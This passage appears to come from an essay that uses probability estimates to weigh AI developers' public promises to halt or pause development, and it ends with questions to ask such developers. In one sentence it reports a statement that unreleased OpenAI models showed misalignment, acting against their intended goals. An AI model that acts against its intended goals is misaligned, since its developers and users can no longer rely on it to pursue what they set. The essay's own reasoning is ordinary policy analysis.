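In the first table, making an expected promise raised the estimated chance of halting from 18 to 20 percent, while failing to make it lowered the estimate to 9 percent. Silence is the stronger evidence because it is rare. This holds only if the developer had an obvious occasion to speak. If nobody had asked, perhaps 90 percent of committed developers and 95 percent of uncommitted ones would have said nothing, and silence would lower the estimate only to 17 percent.

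Silence should count more against a developer when it could have proved its claim. A developer that has adopted a written procedure for halting can show it to an inspector. If it refuses, the inspector can reasonably suspect that the procedure is weak or doesn't exist. No document can prove what managers will do under pressure, so she should infer less from silence about intentions.

A retracted promise usually leaves the estimate lower than if the developer had never made the promise. If 10 percent of committed developers and 30 percent of uncommitted ones would retract it, the retraction has a likelihood ratio of one third, and the estimate falls from 20 to 11 percent. The ratio should be closer to 1 for an early and open retraction, like Anthropic's, than for a late one.

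A developer's reasons for retracting a promise can matter more than what the retraction reveals about its type. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it thought a careful developer shouldn't stop alone. In June it again warned that rivals would race ahead of any company that did, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). A developer can sincerely believe this and care deeply about safety. But if committed developers with that belief would halt only 20 percent of the time in a close race, an outsider's starting estimate of the chance of a halt in such a race should be 8 percent, not 18.

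### Admissions that hurt the speaker

People reasonably give more weight to a statement that harms the speaker. In August Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against their intended goals. The company was expected to sell shares at some point, and the admission could have put off investors and customers. An outsider should mainly raise their estimate of the chance that a trigger will occur. The admission is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would then halt, because a developer can admit to a problem and expect to fix it while continuing to build.

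Some statements that sound like admissions also promote the developer. A developer that says "our models may be dangerous" is also telling investors that its models are powerful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A developer with no intention of halting could have made the same call, though this doesn't show that Amodei's was insincere.

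A refusal to slow down alone, such as Anthropic's, is a more genuine admission because it is unwelcome to regulators.

### Vague wording

By August the leading companies had all settled on the word "pacing", which Axios calls "more anodyne" than the alternatives. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner took it to mean that developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than accepting a fixed delay. A developer could therefore meet her definition without ever halting.

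Outsiders can also interpret a vague statement in opposite ways. In June OpenAI said that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). Outsiders could read this as an argument for strong regulation or as an excuse not to stop without it. Two months later OpenAI paused some work on its own, which neither reading would have led them to expect.

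A vague statement is evidence against commitment if the developer could have been precise. If 40 percent of committed developers would name a specific trigger for halting, compared with 10 percent of uncommitted ones, a statement without a trigger has a likelihood ratio of 60/90, or two thirds. It lowers the estimated probability that the developer is committed from 18 to 13 percent. The ratio should be closer to 1 if the managers don't yet know which tests will be reliable, since committed developers would then be vague too.

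### Are these numbers only guesses?

Nobody knows what share of developers are committed, or how often each type would make a promise, and real developers don't fall into two types. The range of estimates is also too wide to be of much use as a forecast. The chance of halting after a promise and a costly act is 10 percent if all five inputs in the earlier table take their lower values, and 85 percent if they all take their higher values.

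The calculation is more useful for showing how far a given statement can move the estimate, and some of those limits don't require any guess about types. Developers that both promise and halt can't outnumber developers that halt, so if the promise doesn't itself change behavior,

$$P(\text{halt}\mid\text{promise})\le\frac{P(\text{halt})}{P(\text{promise})}$$

In the first example, 83 percent of all developers make the promise, so it can't raise an estimate of 18 percent above 22 percent, whatever share of each type makes it. Outsiders can often count how many developers have made a promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it reviewed set conditions for halting development when safeguards are insufficient. If nearly every developer with a policy has such a clause, the clause can barely raise the estimate.

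The highest past follow-through rate, about 90 percent, came from large companies that had decided to leave Russia, and a promise to halt is harder to rely on than theirs. An estimate above 90 percent would therefore be hard to justify for any developer, and 70 percent may well be generous for a committed one.

If a promise to halt depends on an event with a 2 percent chance, the chance that the promise leads to a halt is at most 2 percent. An outsider who accepts the 2 percent figure can use this limit even if they dispute every other number.

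### Questions to ask about any such statement

Some published proposals show what a more complete statement would contain. In an example from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the trigger is a model's ability to help someone produce and release a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that couldn't protect such a model from misuse and theft would neither deploy nor store it. *Coordinated Pausing* adds that a developer whose model fails should notify other developers, who would pause related work too. A commentary from the National University of Singapore criticizes Anthropic's June proposal for not saying what would have to happen before a pause could end.

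An outsider can put these questions to any developer that says it would halt:

1. What exactly would stop? Postponing one training run is much easier than ceasing to build more capable models.
2. What would trigger the halt, and how likely is that within the next few years?
3. Who decides whether the trigger has occurred, and could anyone outside the company find out if they ignored it?
4. Does the promise also depend on rivals or governments? If so, how likely are they to do their part?
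5. Would a developer that had no intention of halting say the same thing? How many developers already have?
6. What has this developer done that an uncommitted one would have found too expensive?
7. What would it lose by halting, and what would it lose by carrying on after saying that it would halt?
8. How much notice must it give before withdrawing the promise?
9. Who decides when work can resume, and on what evidence?
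10. If it gives a number, what decisions has it forecast before, and how did those forecasts turn out?
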